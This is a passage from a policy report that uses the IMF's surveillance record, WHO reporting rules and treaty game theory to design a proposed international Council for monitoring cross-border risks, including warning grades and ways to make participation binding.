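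Money also limited the Fund's surveillance. A financial assessment took 18 to 24 months from first contact to Board discussion. Staff spending in the department responsible had only returned to its mid-2000s level, about 9% of the Fund's own budget, although the department's duties had grown. Lamdany and colleagues proposed keeping the five-yearly assessment compulsory for only the five most important financial systems and choosing the others according to risk. The Board instead lengthened the compulsory list in 2021. A powerful member finds it harder to escape assessment under a fixed list, but the list takes up specialists who may be needed in a riskier country outside it.

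### How often governments follow the advice

Even accurate surveillance is of little use if governments ignore it. The best figures on traction, meaning how far governments act on the advice, come from a background paper for the IMF's *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2021). Fund staff wrote it, but its results are not all flattering.

A study of about 2,600 IMF consultation reports written between 2000 and 2018 found that governments agreed with the Fund 75% of the time on average. It used a language model trained to label each paragraph on the government's views as agreeing, partly agreeing or disagreeing. The model was right in about 81% of cases. A more serious weakness is that IMF staff write these paragraphs and may play down disagreement. However, the results generally held when the study applied the model to statements by the countries' own directors.

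Governments can easily agree with advice without following it, so the study also examined what they did. It used a database of 200 reports on 50 countries (nine advanced economies, 25 emerging markets and 16 low-income countries) between 2014 and 2018. Governments implemented 54% of the recommendations, a figure that appears to include partial implementation. When they did not, the main reasons were lack of capacity, domestic politics and disagreement with the advice.

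The 54% does not measure the Fund's influence, because a government that announces a reform, hears the Fund recommend it and then carries it out counts as a success. Governments were more likely to implement a recommendation if it was already in their plans, which was particularly common for monetary policy in rich countries. The average also does not reflect how important each recommendation is. A country could adopt most of the Fund's minor suggestions and reject the one that would prevent a crisis.

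Agreement with IMF staff was lowest in advanced economies and highest in low-income countries. It was also higher in smaller economies, in countries less open to foreign capital, and in those with smaller IMF quotas, the capital subscriptions that largely determine a member's votes. Governments agreed more readily with staff warnings about budget risks than with warnings about risks in the financial sector, the source of the 2008 crisis.

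The paper's summary describes traction as strongest in low-income countries on every measure, but the section on implementation finds no significant difference between income groups. One likely explanation is that rich countries carry out advice that matches their existing plans. Bossone identifies a more important weakness, which is that traction is lower in large, financially open economies, especially for advice about the harm their policies cause in other countries. A global surveillance body is most justified in these cases.

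### Lending, and influence without it

The Fund has much more leverage over countries that borrow from it. It usually pays out loans in instalments and can withhold the next one if the government misses agreed conditions. It has no such leverage over a large creditor state, which finances the Fund and does not expect to borrow. Countries can also take steps to avoid needing the Fund. The IEO notes that very few Asian emerging markets have sought IMF financing since their traumatic crisis of the late 1990s.

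The 2021 figures are consistent with this. Across 172 lending programmes in about 100 countries, governments agreed with the Fund's advice more during a programme than before or after it. The drop afterwards was larger when the Fund had paid out money than when the loan was precautionary, arranged as insurance. The money probably explains some of the agreement. But a government in crisis may also see more merit in the advice, and the figures for programme periods often come from documents that combined the country review with the loan review, much of which governments had already negotiated.

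The Council would have no loans to offer, so its supporters need evidence that surveillance can influence governments in other ways, such as by giving them information. In the 2021 surveys, about 80% of national authorities and 60% of Executive Directors said that recent IMF advice had influenced policy or debate. Officials particularly wanted to hear about other countries' experience. Lamdany and colleagues found that financial assessments were the main, and sometimes the only, independent examination of the whole financial sector in low-income countries and some emerging markets.

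Surveillance can also influence governments through markets. A published assessment can reassure foreign investors or give them a reason to charge a government more for its debt, so even a country that never borrows from the Fund may care what the Fund's staff write. Surveillance has also influenced domestic debate, where some officials used the recommendations to bring rival regulators together and build political support for reforms they already wanted.

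The Fund's response to the 2008 crisis shows that it can sometimes influence large states. By November 2008 it was urging countries that could afford it to spend a combined extra 2% of world GDP. In the IEO's *IMF Surveillance Following the Crisis*, officials and outside observers describe the call as influential. Many governments did spend more, which helped to shorten the recession, but they already had strong reasons to do so because their own economies were shrinking.

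The main weakness of the reply is that information, markets and domestic debate work best when the advice serves the country that receives it. Voters have little reason to demand a costly reform that mostly benefits foreigners, and bondholders care about being repaid rather than about the danger a government's policies pose to its neighbours. A Council without money could help governments reduce risks to their own countries, but it would have less influence over the risks they impose on others.

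### The fundamental asymmetry

Bossone's 2024 paper for the IEO, which expresses his own views and not the office's, offers as an explanation the "fundamental asymmetry" between risks that cross borders and authority that stays with national governments. He regards the asymmetry as a deliberate political choice that governments have consistently maintained.

His evidence is how they behaved after 2008. The leaders of the G20 made their own group the main forum for economic cooperation and set up a process for assessing one another's policies, with the Fund as technical adviser. They created the FSB to coordinate financial regulation instead of giving the job to the IMF. The committee of ministers that advises the Fund issued statements of common intent but had no procedure for checking whether members kept to them.

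Bossone distinguishes the Fund as an organisation from the Fund as a collection of member governments. Managers and staff want surveillance to guide international cooperation, but members want to protect their freedom of action, and developing countries also suspect that rich ones have too much influence over the advice. Staff can therefore improve their analysis but cannot make members commit to using it. He thinks fixing this properly would require a change to the treaty, and he sees no realistic prospect of one.

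A new institution would not remove the asymmetry, because the same governments would have to agree to it. The strongest objection to the Council's design is that governments willing to give it real influence could already have given that influence to the IMF. They might accept tighter duties on a narrower subject, or when each fears what the others are doing, as the Americans did with financial assessments. The record of economic surveillance supports only modest hope that they would.

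Bossone also proposes something more practical, a "surveillance track record". Staff would record whether each country followed the Fund's advice and compare the results with their forecasts. The Council could do this from its first review, when it has no reputation to protect. The record would show which warnings analysts had missed and which members regularly ignored warnings, though it would not prove that the advice caused the result.

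### Climate as a test of a wider mandate

The IMF has extended its surveillance to climate change, a subject far from its original expertise. Its country reviews always cover exchange-rate, monetary, budget and financial policies. They cover other subjects only if these significantly affect a country's present or future balance of payments or domestic stability. Staff call this test "macrocriticality".

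The rule is flexible but hard to apply. A review in 2014 warned that it could hugely expand the Fund's advice, so in 2015 staff added a test of expertise. They should analyse any issue critical to the economy but give policy advice only where the Fund knows the subject. Guidance issued in 2022 linked the climate version of the test to adaptation, the global move away from fossil fuels and each country's emissions targets, but still left the decision to each country team.

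*Climate Change in IMF Surveillance and Analytical Work* (Volz and Wojnilower, 2026) evaluated the IMF's coverage of climate change since 2021, using interviews, surveys and country reviews for 19 countries and the euro area. It found that coverage had grown considerably, largely because members wanted it, but was uneven. Staff wrote mostly about budgets and, to a lesser extent, finance, and said little about monetary and exchange-rate policy. They gave more attention to cutting emissions than to adapting to a warmer climate or managing the economic risks of the global transition. Early on, the work lacked staff, money and detailed guidance.

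Governments generally valued the work, and some said it had helped them carry out policies, but they sometimes found the advice too general. Eleven of the 19 countries had an IMF lending arrangement, and ten of those had used a facility that lends for long-term problems such as climate change. The sample therefore leans towards countries that had a financial reason to engage with the Fund on the subject.

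The macrocriticality rule also fits global risks badly, because it starts from a country's own stability. Rising seas threaten the economy of the Marshall Islands, one of the 20 cases, but a large emitter may add to that threat without destabilising its own economy. The 2012 surveillance decision also lets staff raise the matter, but only if the harm could disrupt the international monetary system. In 2021, according to Bossone, the directors generally agreed that staff should be "strongly encouraged" to cover emissions policy in the largest emitters, but they did not make it compulsory. A Council that adopted the same test would examine countries harmed by a risk more readily than countries causing it.

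Political support for the wider mandate has also been unstable. In 2018 only a few directors wanted the Fund to tackle climate change more systematically, but in 2021 most did. In a speech in Washington in April 2025, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Fund of mission creep and said it spent too much time on climate change, among other subjects. Other critics accept the subject but want firm limits. A contributor to a volume marking the IEO's twentieth year argued that the Fund must study "stranded assets", such as coal mines that lose their value, because they could threaten banks. But they thought it misguided for the Fund to advise on technologies for cutting emissions from power plants.

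The Council could avoid part of this quarrel if its treaty named the risks it covers, but it would still need specialists in each of them. The IMF had decades of experience in economics when it took on climate, and it still struggled to give detailed advice. The Council would have to build expertise in several fields at once.

### The current review of surveillance

The Fund reviews its whole surveillance system about every five years. The 2021 review set four priorities: confronting uncertainty, limiting harmful spillovers, promoting "economic sustainability" and making policy advice more consistent. Bossone found that directors understood economic sustainability differently, and he warned that the analytical tools had grown so numerous that staff and governments might be unable to absorb them all.

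The IEO published an evaluation of the Fund's budget advice in December 2025 to inform the next review, which was still under way in April 2026. The Bretton Woods Project, a long-standing critic of the IMF and the World Bank, argued in *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) that the evaluation confirmed many shortcomings civil society researchers had already found.

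One old complaint is that internal clearance and negotiation with governments weaken the Fund's messages. Before 2008, a staff member who worked on a large country described the final meetings with officials as "negotiation sessions on language". By 2019 the IEO had evidence that different procedures could produce franker work. The *Global Financial Stability Report* carries a disclaimer that the views are its authors' own, and they do not have to maintain a relationship with the governments they criticise. The small team behind the IMF's part of the Early Warning Exercise skips the usual review by other departments and reports directly to the Fund's second-in-command.

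Less clearance can also let errors through. French, German and Chinese officials complained that the *Global Financial Stability Report* misread their financial systems, and some of the Fund's country specialists said they had too little time to check drafts for errors. Some governments wanted to see the text before publication, while others feared that this would dilute it. The Council could let governments correct facts but give them no say over the conclusions, although there will often be disagreement about whether a statement is a fact or a conclusion.

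### What would transfer to other risks

| Feature of IMF surveillance | Would it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews of every member | Yes | A fixed timetable keeps a risk under review after public attention moves on. It does not guarantee that reviewers will recognise the danger. |
| Extra duties for the most important members | Yes | Their failures do the most harm elsewhere, and the United States declined an assessment while it was voluntary. |
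| An independent evaluation office | Yes | Its staff can find faults that managers and members would rather not discuss. |
| A frank report outside normal clearance | Yes | Authors who do not depend on a government's goodwill can criticise it more openly. They still need someone to check their facts. |
| A legal duty to supply data | Partly | Governments can provide official figures, but private companies hold much of the information about advanced AI. |
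| Pressure from investors | Partly | Investors watch a country's debt closely. They have less reason to penalise poor pandemic planning or weak AI safety. |
| Common measures for comparing countries | Partly | Economists have long-established national accounts. Experts on newer risks would first have to agree on what to measure. |
| Leverage through loans | No | The Council would have no money to lend, and large creditor states escape this pressure even at the IMF. |
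| The macrocriticality test | No | It asks whether a problem threatens the country under review, while the Council must also look for harm to others. |

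## Deciding what to watch and how to report it

The IMF begins each country review with its main subjects settled, but the Council would have to choose its own and set up a way to monitor them. This work has seven steps: choosing the risks, setting an entry test, choosing indicators, securing data, analysing how risks are linked, issuing warnings and following them up. Each step has a typical way of failing, and outsiders can spot signs of most of these failures.

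### Choosing the risks

Candidate risks are easy to find. One database at MIT lists about 1,600 from AI alone, according to Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2026), which draws on a survey of 34 countries, reports that governments now commonly publish national risk registers, which was the exception in 2016. These registers are a sensible starting point because governments have already accepted that the risks in them are real. But each register covers risks to the country that wrote it, so council staff would have to add the risks that country poses to others.

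Shortening the list is harder. IMF staff keep an internal matrix of global risks. The September 2013 version, which Robinson (2014) reproduces in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, contained just twelve, each rated low, medium or high. One was a sustained fall in commodity prices, which staff rated low. Oil prices then collapsed in the second half of 2014. This does not prove the rating wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Because the risk was on the list, staff could test countries against it before prices fell.

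A risk list goes wrong when staff never remove anything from it or when it follows the news. A sign of the second problem is that staff tend to add new risks in the year after a disaster. Capping the list's length, and publishing a reason for every removal, would force staff to rank the risks.

### Three entry tests

| Entry test | What it lets in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list in the treaty | Risks that governments have already named, with no argument about whether they qualify | Anything new. A list of diseases drawn up in 2002 would not have included SARS, the respiratory disease that spread between continents in 2003. |
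| Severity threshold, such as the death of 10% of the world's population | Nuclear war, large asteroid impacts, super-volcanic eruptions and the worst pandemics | The 2008 financial crisis, and risks whose worst case nobody can estimate |
| Spillover test: could a failure in one state do serious harm in others? | Banking collapses, contagious diseases and cyberattacks | Disasters that stay within one country, however deadly, and shocks such as an asteroid that no state's failure causes |

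The spillover test is closest to the Council's remit. It needs a threshold for "serious", because almost any large country's policies affect its neighbours a little. It also differs from the IMF's macrocriticality test, which starts from the stability of the country under review.

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines elements of all three tests in its rules for reporting outbreaks, which bind nearly every state. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the current text. For four diseases, among them smallpox and SARS, a government must report even a single case. For a longer list, which includes cholera and Ebola, it must apply a short test. It must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even one of unknown cause. The test has four questions:

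- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tried this test on 175 past events, including new pathogens and drug-resistant infections. An investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern. The test flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the other 129, so only about 35% of its alerts were right.

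The investigator and the experts agreed on international spread for 81% of events and on travel or trade restrictions for 96%, but on seriousness for only 50% and on unusualness for only 58%. The 96% may make restrictions look easier to judge than they are, since they are probably rare and "no" is then usually the right answer. The investigator also applied the criteria mechanically, while national officials use their judgement and report less. Even so, the results suggest that people are better at judging whether a danger will spread than how bad it will be, which is a practical reason to prefer spillover to severity as the main test.

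A workable rule would have the Council monitor any risk that could spread from one state and seriously harm several others. A short fixed list would cover dangers that need no debate, and a separate rule would cover shocks that hit many states at once, such as an asteroid strike. The most likely failure is that members argue about whether a risk qualifies until it has already happened. A growing backlog of undecided cases would be a sign of this. The treaty could set a deadline for each decision, after which the Council would monitor the risk by default.

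### Choosing indicators

Once the council decides to watch a risk, its staff need measures that show whether the risk is growing. In the IMF's vulnerability exercises, models use economic data to give each country a vulnerability rating, and the Fund's specialists on that country rate it from their own knowledge. The specialists decide the final rating. According to Robinson, the two ratings agreed for two-thirds of 145 countries in the summer of 2013, and where they differed, the specialists' rating was higher about as often as it was lower. This is mildly reassuring, because specialists who wanted to protect the countries they cover would have lowered the ratings more often than they raised them.

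Indicators also have to make sense to the people meant to act on them. For years the *Global Financial Stability Report* used a web-shaped chart, the "Spidergram", to show how risks had changed over the previous six months. Most officials interviewed by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office had trouble understanding it. The chart mixed data of very different frequencies and did not show the judgements behind it. In April 2018 the Fund replaced it with an index of financial conditions and an estimate of how badly growth might turn out.

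The measures must stay comparable from year to year, or nobody can tell whether a policy is working. Staff can improve their methods often and still keep a usable series if they recalculate the earlier years each time. When indicators fail, ratings change and officials cannot explain why. Many of the national officials Robinson interviewed called the IMF's models a "black box", and he thought this made governments less likely to act on the results.

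### Securing the data

Fournier-Tombs sorts the UN's existing risk monitoring into four approaches. The examples below are hers, but the last column is this report's judgement of where each approach would suit the Council.

| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scope | Working example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | Global | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Risks with a shared global cause, such as climate change |
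| UN | UN | National | Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which rates hunger on a five-level scale | Risks that are worst where governments have few resources, such as famine |
| National bodies | National bodies, after which the UN compiles the results | National and global | WHO's monitoring of epidemics | Risks whose first evidence is local and needs a quick response, such as outbreaks and nuclear accidents |
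| UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal | Known hazards whose effects depend on local conditions, such as floods |

The categories are a little loose. The IPCC, for example, reviews published research and does not take measurements. Each approach also has a weakness. Global assessments can overlook local conditions. National assessments by the UN are expensive and require it to work with many agencies. Reports by governments vary in quality and may arrive late or incomplete. A data portal is cheap, but nobody is responsible for issuing warnings.

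At the IMF, which fits none of the four, governments collect most of the data and the Fund's staff analyse them, both for each country and for the world. This costs less than sending international teams to collect all the data, and it stops a government from assessing itself. It is the natural default for the Council wherever governments hold the data, as they do for banks and hospitals but mostly not for advanced AI.

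The drawback is that analysts depend on what a government gives them. WHO can partly get around this by taking up reports from other sources and asking the government concerned to verify them. The government must reply within 24 hours. If it declines WHO's help and the danger is large enough, WHO "should" ("may" before the 2024 amendments) share what it knows with other states.

Data will likely arrive late at this step. The Council could measure the delay between the date a figure refers to and the date it arrives, and publish it for every member. This would put some pressure on slow governments before penalties were considered.

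### Analysing the links between risks

The main argument for the Council is that it would see how risks combine, but there are far too many combinations to study. The 28 risks in the UN's survey form 378 pairs, or 756 links if the effect of war on hunger counts separately from the effect of hunger on war. If the survey counted links this way, its 705 recorded connections cover almost all the possible links, which gives analysts little idea of where to look.

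The IMF's method is more selective. For low-income countries, staff take a shock from the risk matrix, such as a fall in commodity prices, and estimate its effect on each country's growth, budget and external accounts. Council staff could do the same across fields. They might estimate how a severe pandemic would affect food supplies, power grids and banks, then repeat the exercise with two shocks at once.

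The most developed proposal for integrating surveillance is *Securing the Benefits of Interconnected Financial Markets* (2018), by the Eminent Persons Group that the G20 appointed to review the global financial system. The group argued that no single institution could keep track of all the risks. Before 2008, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) noticed fairly early how problems could cascade, but the Financial Stability Forum missed the root causes and the IMF was late to see how the damage would spread to other countries.

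The group therefore proposed a "global risk map", which a joint team from the IMF, the FSB and the BIS would keep up to date. Each institution would still make its own assessment and flag its own risks. The map would show where they disagreed, because the group feared a "diluted consensus". The group also noted that confidentiality rules hindered data sharing, and called for agreed procedures for it.

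Joint work of this kind takes a lot of work. The IMF and the FSB used to agree a list of key risks for their twice-yearly Early Warning Exercise. They dropped the list in 2012, partly because of the effort and because it often had little connection with what they finally presented. Senior IMF officials later told the IEO that closer integration could make it harder for the Fund to raise unusual concerns. The Eminent Persons Group proposed a shared map of risks with separate opinions, which is a reasonable compromise, though the joint team would need its own staff and budget.

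Without such a team, each department writes about its own risk and nobody is responsible for analysing what happens when two risks coincide. One sign of this problem is a report with a chapter on every risk but none on how they interact. By 2014 the IMF had nine risk exercises run by five departments, and both staff and policymakers found the output hard to absorb.

### How often a warning would be right

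Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a warning system catches 80% of crises but raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet years. In 1,000 years there would be 20 crisis years, and the system would catch 16 of them. It would also raise 98 false alarms in the 980 quiet years, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, would be right. The same numbers apply to 50 countries over 20 years.

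The system is still useful, because an alarm raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 2% to 14% and the absence of one lowers it to less than 0.5%. Most alarms are false because most years are quiet, and the share of false alarms grows as crises become rarer. About a quarter of the events that Edelstein and colleagues studied were of real international concern. If only 2% had been, about 3% of the WHO test's alarms would have been correct.

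A second check can help. Suppose another team has the same record as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first team's. Over 1,000 years, the results would be as follows.

| Who raises the alarm | Number of years | Years with a crisis | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 23 | 13 | 57% |
| One team only | 183 | 6 | 3.5% |
| Neither team | 795 | 1 | 0.1% |

The Council could issue a "watch" when only one team raises the alarm and a "warning" when both do. Most warnings would be right. Warnings alone would catch only 64% of crises, fewer than one team working alone, but watches and warnings together would catch 96%.

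These gains depend on the teams being independent. If the second team always agreed with the first, the figure would go back to 14%. Given the groupthink at the Fund before 2008, a second team of its own economists would probably have missed the crisis too.

How governments should respond to each grade depends on how much a missed crisis costs compared with a false alarm. If they acted only on warnings, they would respond to about 10 false alarms and miss 7 crises. If they also acted on watches, they would respond to about 186 false alarms and miss one crisis. Acting on watches would therefore catch about six more crises but add 176 false alarms. If early action prevents all the damage from a crisis, this is worthwhile when a missed crisis costs more than about 28 times as much as a false alarm. If early action prevents only half the damage, the threshold rises to about 55 times.

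A severe pandemic easily passes that test if the response to a watch is cheap, such as more laboratory testing, but it may not if the response is to close borders. Governments should therefore attach cheap precautions to a watch and keep the costly ones for a warning. The calculation does not account for people ceasing to listen after enough false alarms. A separate name for the lower grade should reduce this problem, because people would not expect most watches to come true.

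Some bodies already grade their alerts. Denmark's financial watchdog, the Systemic Risk Council, distinguishes in its *Statements* between an "observation", when risks may be building up, a "warning", when there are clear indications that they are, and a "recommendation", which proposes a specific remedy. WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern and, since September 2025, a "pandemic emergency". A pandemic emergency, the higher grade, requires wide spread, overstretched health systems and substantial disruption, or a high risk of each, as well as a need for coordinated international action. Governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" below the existing emergency, the level at which an early grade that was easy to issue would have been most useful.

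Warnings typically fail because their language is softened. An internal IMF review in 2008 criticised country reports for long, unranked lists of risks and excessive hedging, and judged only about 36% of their discussions of risk satisfactory. Readers can recognise a softened warning by its lack of a probability, a time period and a named recipient. If the Council tied each grade of warning to a published range of probabilities, anyone who wanted to weaken a warning would have to change its stated probability.

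### Making room for dissent

The Eminent Persons Group observed that official opinion tends to lag behind events and that only a minority warned of the 2008 crisis. It wanted those conducting surveillance to seek out contrarian and non-official views systematically, including information from financial markets, but did not explain how.

The IMF had already tried something similar internally. In spring 2013 it set up a Tail Risk Group of staff below the rank of division chief who did no other work on risk. Twice a year they took a fresh look at the official list of global risks and reported to the committee in charge of it, then to management. The idea is inexpensive and worth copying, but the group's members were still IMF economists. In the Fund's 2013 staff survey, fewer than 20% of more junior professional staff agreed that it had a climate in which employees could challenge the traditional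 way of doing things.

One obvious objection is that people remember the dissenters who were right about 2008 and forget those who predicted crises that never came. In the two-team example, an alarm from one team alone is right only 3.5% of the time, and most contrarian warnings would be lone alarms like this. Contrarian warnings should be able to trigger a watch, which takes few resources, but not a full warning.

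The Council would also have to answer dissents, since a warning can be public and still be ignored, as Rajan's was in 2005. Requiring staff to reply in writing to each serious dissent, and to publish both texts, would at least leave a record. If that record is empty after several years, the most likely explanation is that people have stopped objecting.

### Public or confidential warnings

The Early Warning Exercise shows the drawbacks of secrecy. Robinson found that its organisers took no formal minutes and issued no summary of the discussion. Ministers often told their own officials little about it, and those who represented several countries did not always brief the other countries. Very few officials could name any effect on policy. One central bank governor asked staff to look into a risk, and one finance minister used an idea from the meeting in a speech. Those who attended valued the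 chance to hear their colleagues, and IMF staff thought some had changed their minds.

The Eminent Persons Group would keep the meetings closed to avoid alarming markets. After an initial period, the institutions would "assess options" for disclosing the risks and recommendations. That wording would let them delay disclosure indefinitely. Setting a release date when the Council issues the warning would be a firmer commitment.

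The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, decides case by case whether to publish its warnings. According to its *Warnings* page, disclosure can encourage compliance. In November 2016 the board published a warning to Finland about household debt and the limited powers of the Finnish authorities, as the Bank of Finland Bulletin reported. On 25 June 2026 it adopted a warning about cyberattacks that use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. According to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026), the board urged financial institutions to strengthen their defences and supervisors to take the risk into account. A secret warning would have done little here, because so many separate firms have to act on it.

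Denmark's Systemic Risk Council publishes its recommendations unless there is a reason for confidentiality, such as financial stability. This rule is better for the global Council than letting officials decide case by case, which gives every embarrassed government a chance to lobby against publication. With publication as the default, someone has to justify withholding a recommendation.

Publicity can also discourage governments from reporting. A government that expects travel bans as soon as it announces an outbreak has a reason to delay. WHO therefore generally doesn't share a government's report with other states until certain conditions are met, such as when it declares an emergency or confirms international spread. The Council could likewise keep the raw data that governments supply confidential while publishing its own conclusions. If the number of confidential warnings keeps rising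 and none is ever made public, the Council is keeping them secret out of habit.

### Following up

Article 16 of the ESRB's founding regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 16 Warnings and recommendations* (2019), requires it to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk. The ESRB also monitors whether anyone deals with the risk after the warning. Its recommendations carry a stronger duty to "act or explain", described in the ESRB's *Recommendations*, under which the recipient may refuse but must give reasons. The Council could extend this duty to its highest grade of warning, set a deadline for the reply and publish the reply.

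The reply also has to come from someone with the power to act. The Eminent Persons Group noted that the Early Warning Exercise sometimes produced recommendations outside the remit of the finance officials attending. A Council covering several fields would face this problem more often, so each warning should name the ministry or agency responsible. The Group also noted that the Exercise's topics changed a good deal from one meeting to the next. Each warning should therefore stay on the agenda until the risk has fallen or the Council has withdrawn the warning.

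Governments that neglect their own risk assessments are unlikely to pay more attention to those of an international council. The OECD concluded that the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed a clear gap in how governments use risk assessments to decide where to invest. Few countries have arrangements to hold officials accountable for how they handle disaster risk, and those arrangements generally lack authority. International cooperation is among the least developed and least rehearsed parts of crisis management.

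Exercises might help the Council follow up on its warnings. The OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* includes them to test whether suspected gaps are real and whether proposed solutions work. After a serious warning, the Council could run an exercise with the states concerned, which would reveal more than a written reply. Follow-up has failed if the next report repeats the same recommendation unchanged, even if the states replied on time.

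## Making participation binding

The Council could follow up a warning only with governments that had joined it. Non-members would not have to supply data, receive reviewers or respond to the Council, however much their failures could harm others. Powerful states could stay out most easily, as the United States did with the IMF's financial assessments while they were voluntary.

### Four separate duties

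A treaty could impose four duties on a state: to join, to disclose information, to admit reviewers and to act on their findings. These duties burden governments to very different degrees, so negotiators should treat them separately. Existing treaties combine them in different ways.

| Treaty | How a state becomes bound | Disclose | Admit reviewers | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Articles of Agreement | By becoming a member | Yes, a minimum list of economic data | Yes, through regular consultations | Only on exchange rates and payments, with few exceptions |
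| International Health Regulations | Automatically as a WHO member, unless it objects in time | Yes, outbreaks that could spread abroad | No, outside evaluation is voluntary | It must build basic public health capacities but may ignore WHO's advice |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | By ratifying | Yes, figures on the chemicals it controls | No routine inspections | Yes, it must phase the chemicals out |
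| Chemical Weapons Convention | By ratifying | Yes, weapons and relevant factories | Yes, international inspectors | Yes, it must destroy its weapons |

None of these treaties obliges a state to join. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says a treaty binds "the parties to it", and a state that never ratifies is not a party. The health regulations come closest to requiring participation. Once WHO's assembly adopts them, they apply to every member that does not reject them within a set period. The Council could add new risks or reporting duties this way, but its first members would still have to choose to ratify.

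A state that has joined may also break its promises. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries, but he calls the record of compliance exemplary. States that break treaties damage their reputations and may find it harder to make new ones. A less encouraging explanation is that governments mostly join treaties they expect to be easy to keep.

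In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. A heavy penalty for breaking the rules achieves little if a state can escape it by leaving. In many countries, leaving an environmental agreement is easier than joining one, according to *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance*. Canada left two such agreements in 2013, including the UN convention on desertification.

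### Why states stay out

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that nobody can force a state to join an agreement or stay in it. An agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability).

Suppose 100 identical states face a shared danger. Acting against it, for instance by closely supervising risky laboratories, costs a state 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit worth 3. A state that acts alone loses 7, so none acts. If all 100 acted, each would receive 300 at a cost of 10 and be 290 better off.

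Under a voluntary treaty, each state decides whether to join, and the members then choose together whether to act. Three members would do nothing, because each would pay 10 to receive 9. With a fourth member, each would receive 12 for the same payment, so they would act.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | What the member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop acting | Stays |
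| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four carry on | Leaves |
| 100 | 290 | 297, because the other 99 carry on | Leaves |

The stable coalition therefore has four members. An outsider already gets 12 from the members' efforts and would get only 5 by joining. All 100 states together gain 1,160, which is 4% of the 29,000 they would gain if everyone acted.

The size of the coalition is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up, regardless of the total number of states. A cost of 10 and a benefit of 3 give a coalition of four. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg use a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, and get a coalition of three. A lower cost can make the coalition smaller. If the cost in the first example fell from 10 to 5, two members would be enough to make action worthwhile, and a third would leave. Every state would act only if the cost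 fell below 3, and then they would not need a treaty.

A benefit that only members receive changes the result. A state that leaves the full treaty saves 10 and loses the 3 it received from its own action, so it gains 7. If membership also brings a benefit worth 7, the state gains nothing by leaving, and full membership is stable. If the benefit is worth more than 7, a state does better inside however many others have joined. A benefit of 6 is not enough, because a member of any coalition larger than four would still gain 1 by leaving.

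Many benefits grow with membership. Suppose joining would leave a state 7 units worse off, before counting access to the other members' markets, which is worth 0.1 units for each of them. The state would then break even if 70 others were already in. With fewer, members would leave, and with more, every state would want to join. A treaty can therefore take effect only once 71 states have ratified it, so that no state is bound to a group too small to be worth joining. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* notes that such clauses are particularly common where the temptation to free-ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing, is strong.

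### When states differ

The figure of four depends on assuming that the states are identical, care only about their own payoff, choose once and have only one treaty available. It also depends on assuming that the treaty's members can hold one another to a joint decision and that each additional state that acts adds the same benefit. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions came from particular mathematical examples, although economists have found the same pattern in several of them. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) includes, in its survey of earlier work, a proof that coalitions have at most four members when costs and benefits follow quadratic curves.

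Larger groups can also last if states face the same choice year after year and each believes its exit would end the agreement. But the others would have to give up a useful treaty to punish one deserter, and the deserter may not believe they would.

Differences in size matter because a large state captures more of the benefit of its own actions. Suppose four of the 100 states merged. The new state would pay 40 to do what the four did before and receive 48, so it would act without a treaty, and the other 96 would free-ride.

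*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) derives a rule for a model in which countries differ only in population. A country gains by joining only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. By this rule, China and India, with about 1.4 billion people each, could form a stable pair, but the United States, with about 340 million, would do better outside. Real countries differ in much more than population, but the example shows why small states are especially tempted to free-ride. Joining would require a large effort from a small state and only slightly increase everyone else's effort.

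The evidence on other differences between countries is mixed. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which studied space debris, cites earlier findings that larger coalitions are possible when countries' costs and benefits vary. The 2026 survey describes a less hopeful result, that large coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little. A large membership is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is succeeding.

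The model fits some of the Council's risks poorly because it adds up all states' efforts. One state that conceals an outbreak can undo the work of the other 99. To detect disease early, the Council would need small, poor states as much as large ones, and would have to offer each group different incentives.

### Comparing the levers

| Lever | What an outsider loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
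| Money | Grants and cheap loans | Rich states do not need them, and somebody has to pay |
| Better access to markets | Lower tariffs | Many tariffs are already low, so the loss may be small |
| Technology or vaccines | Supplies and know-how | Refusing vaccines can let a disease spread back to members |
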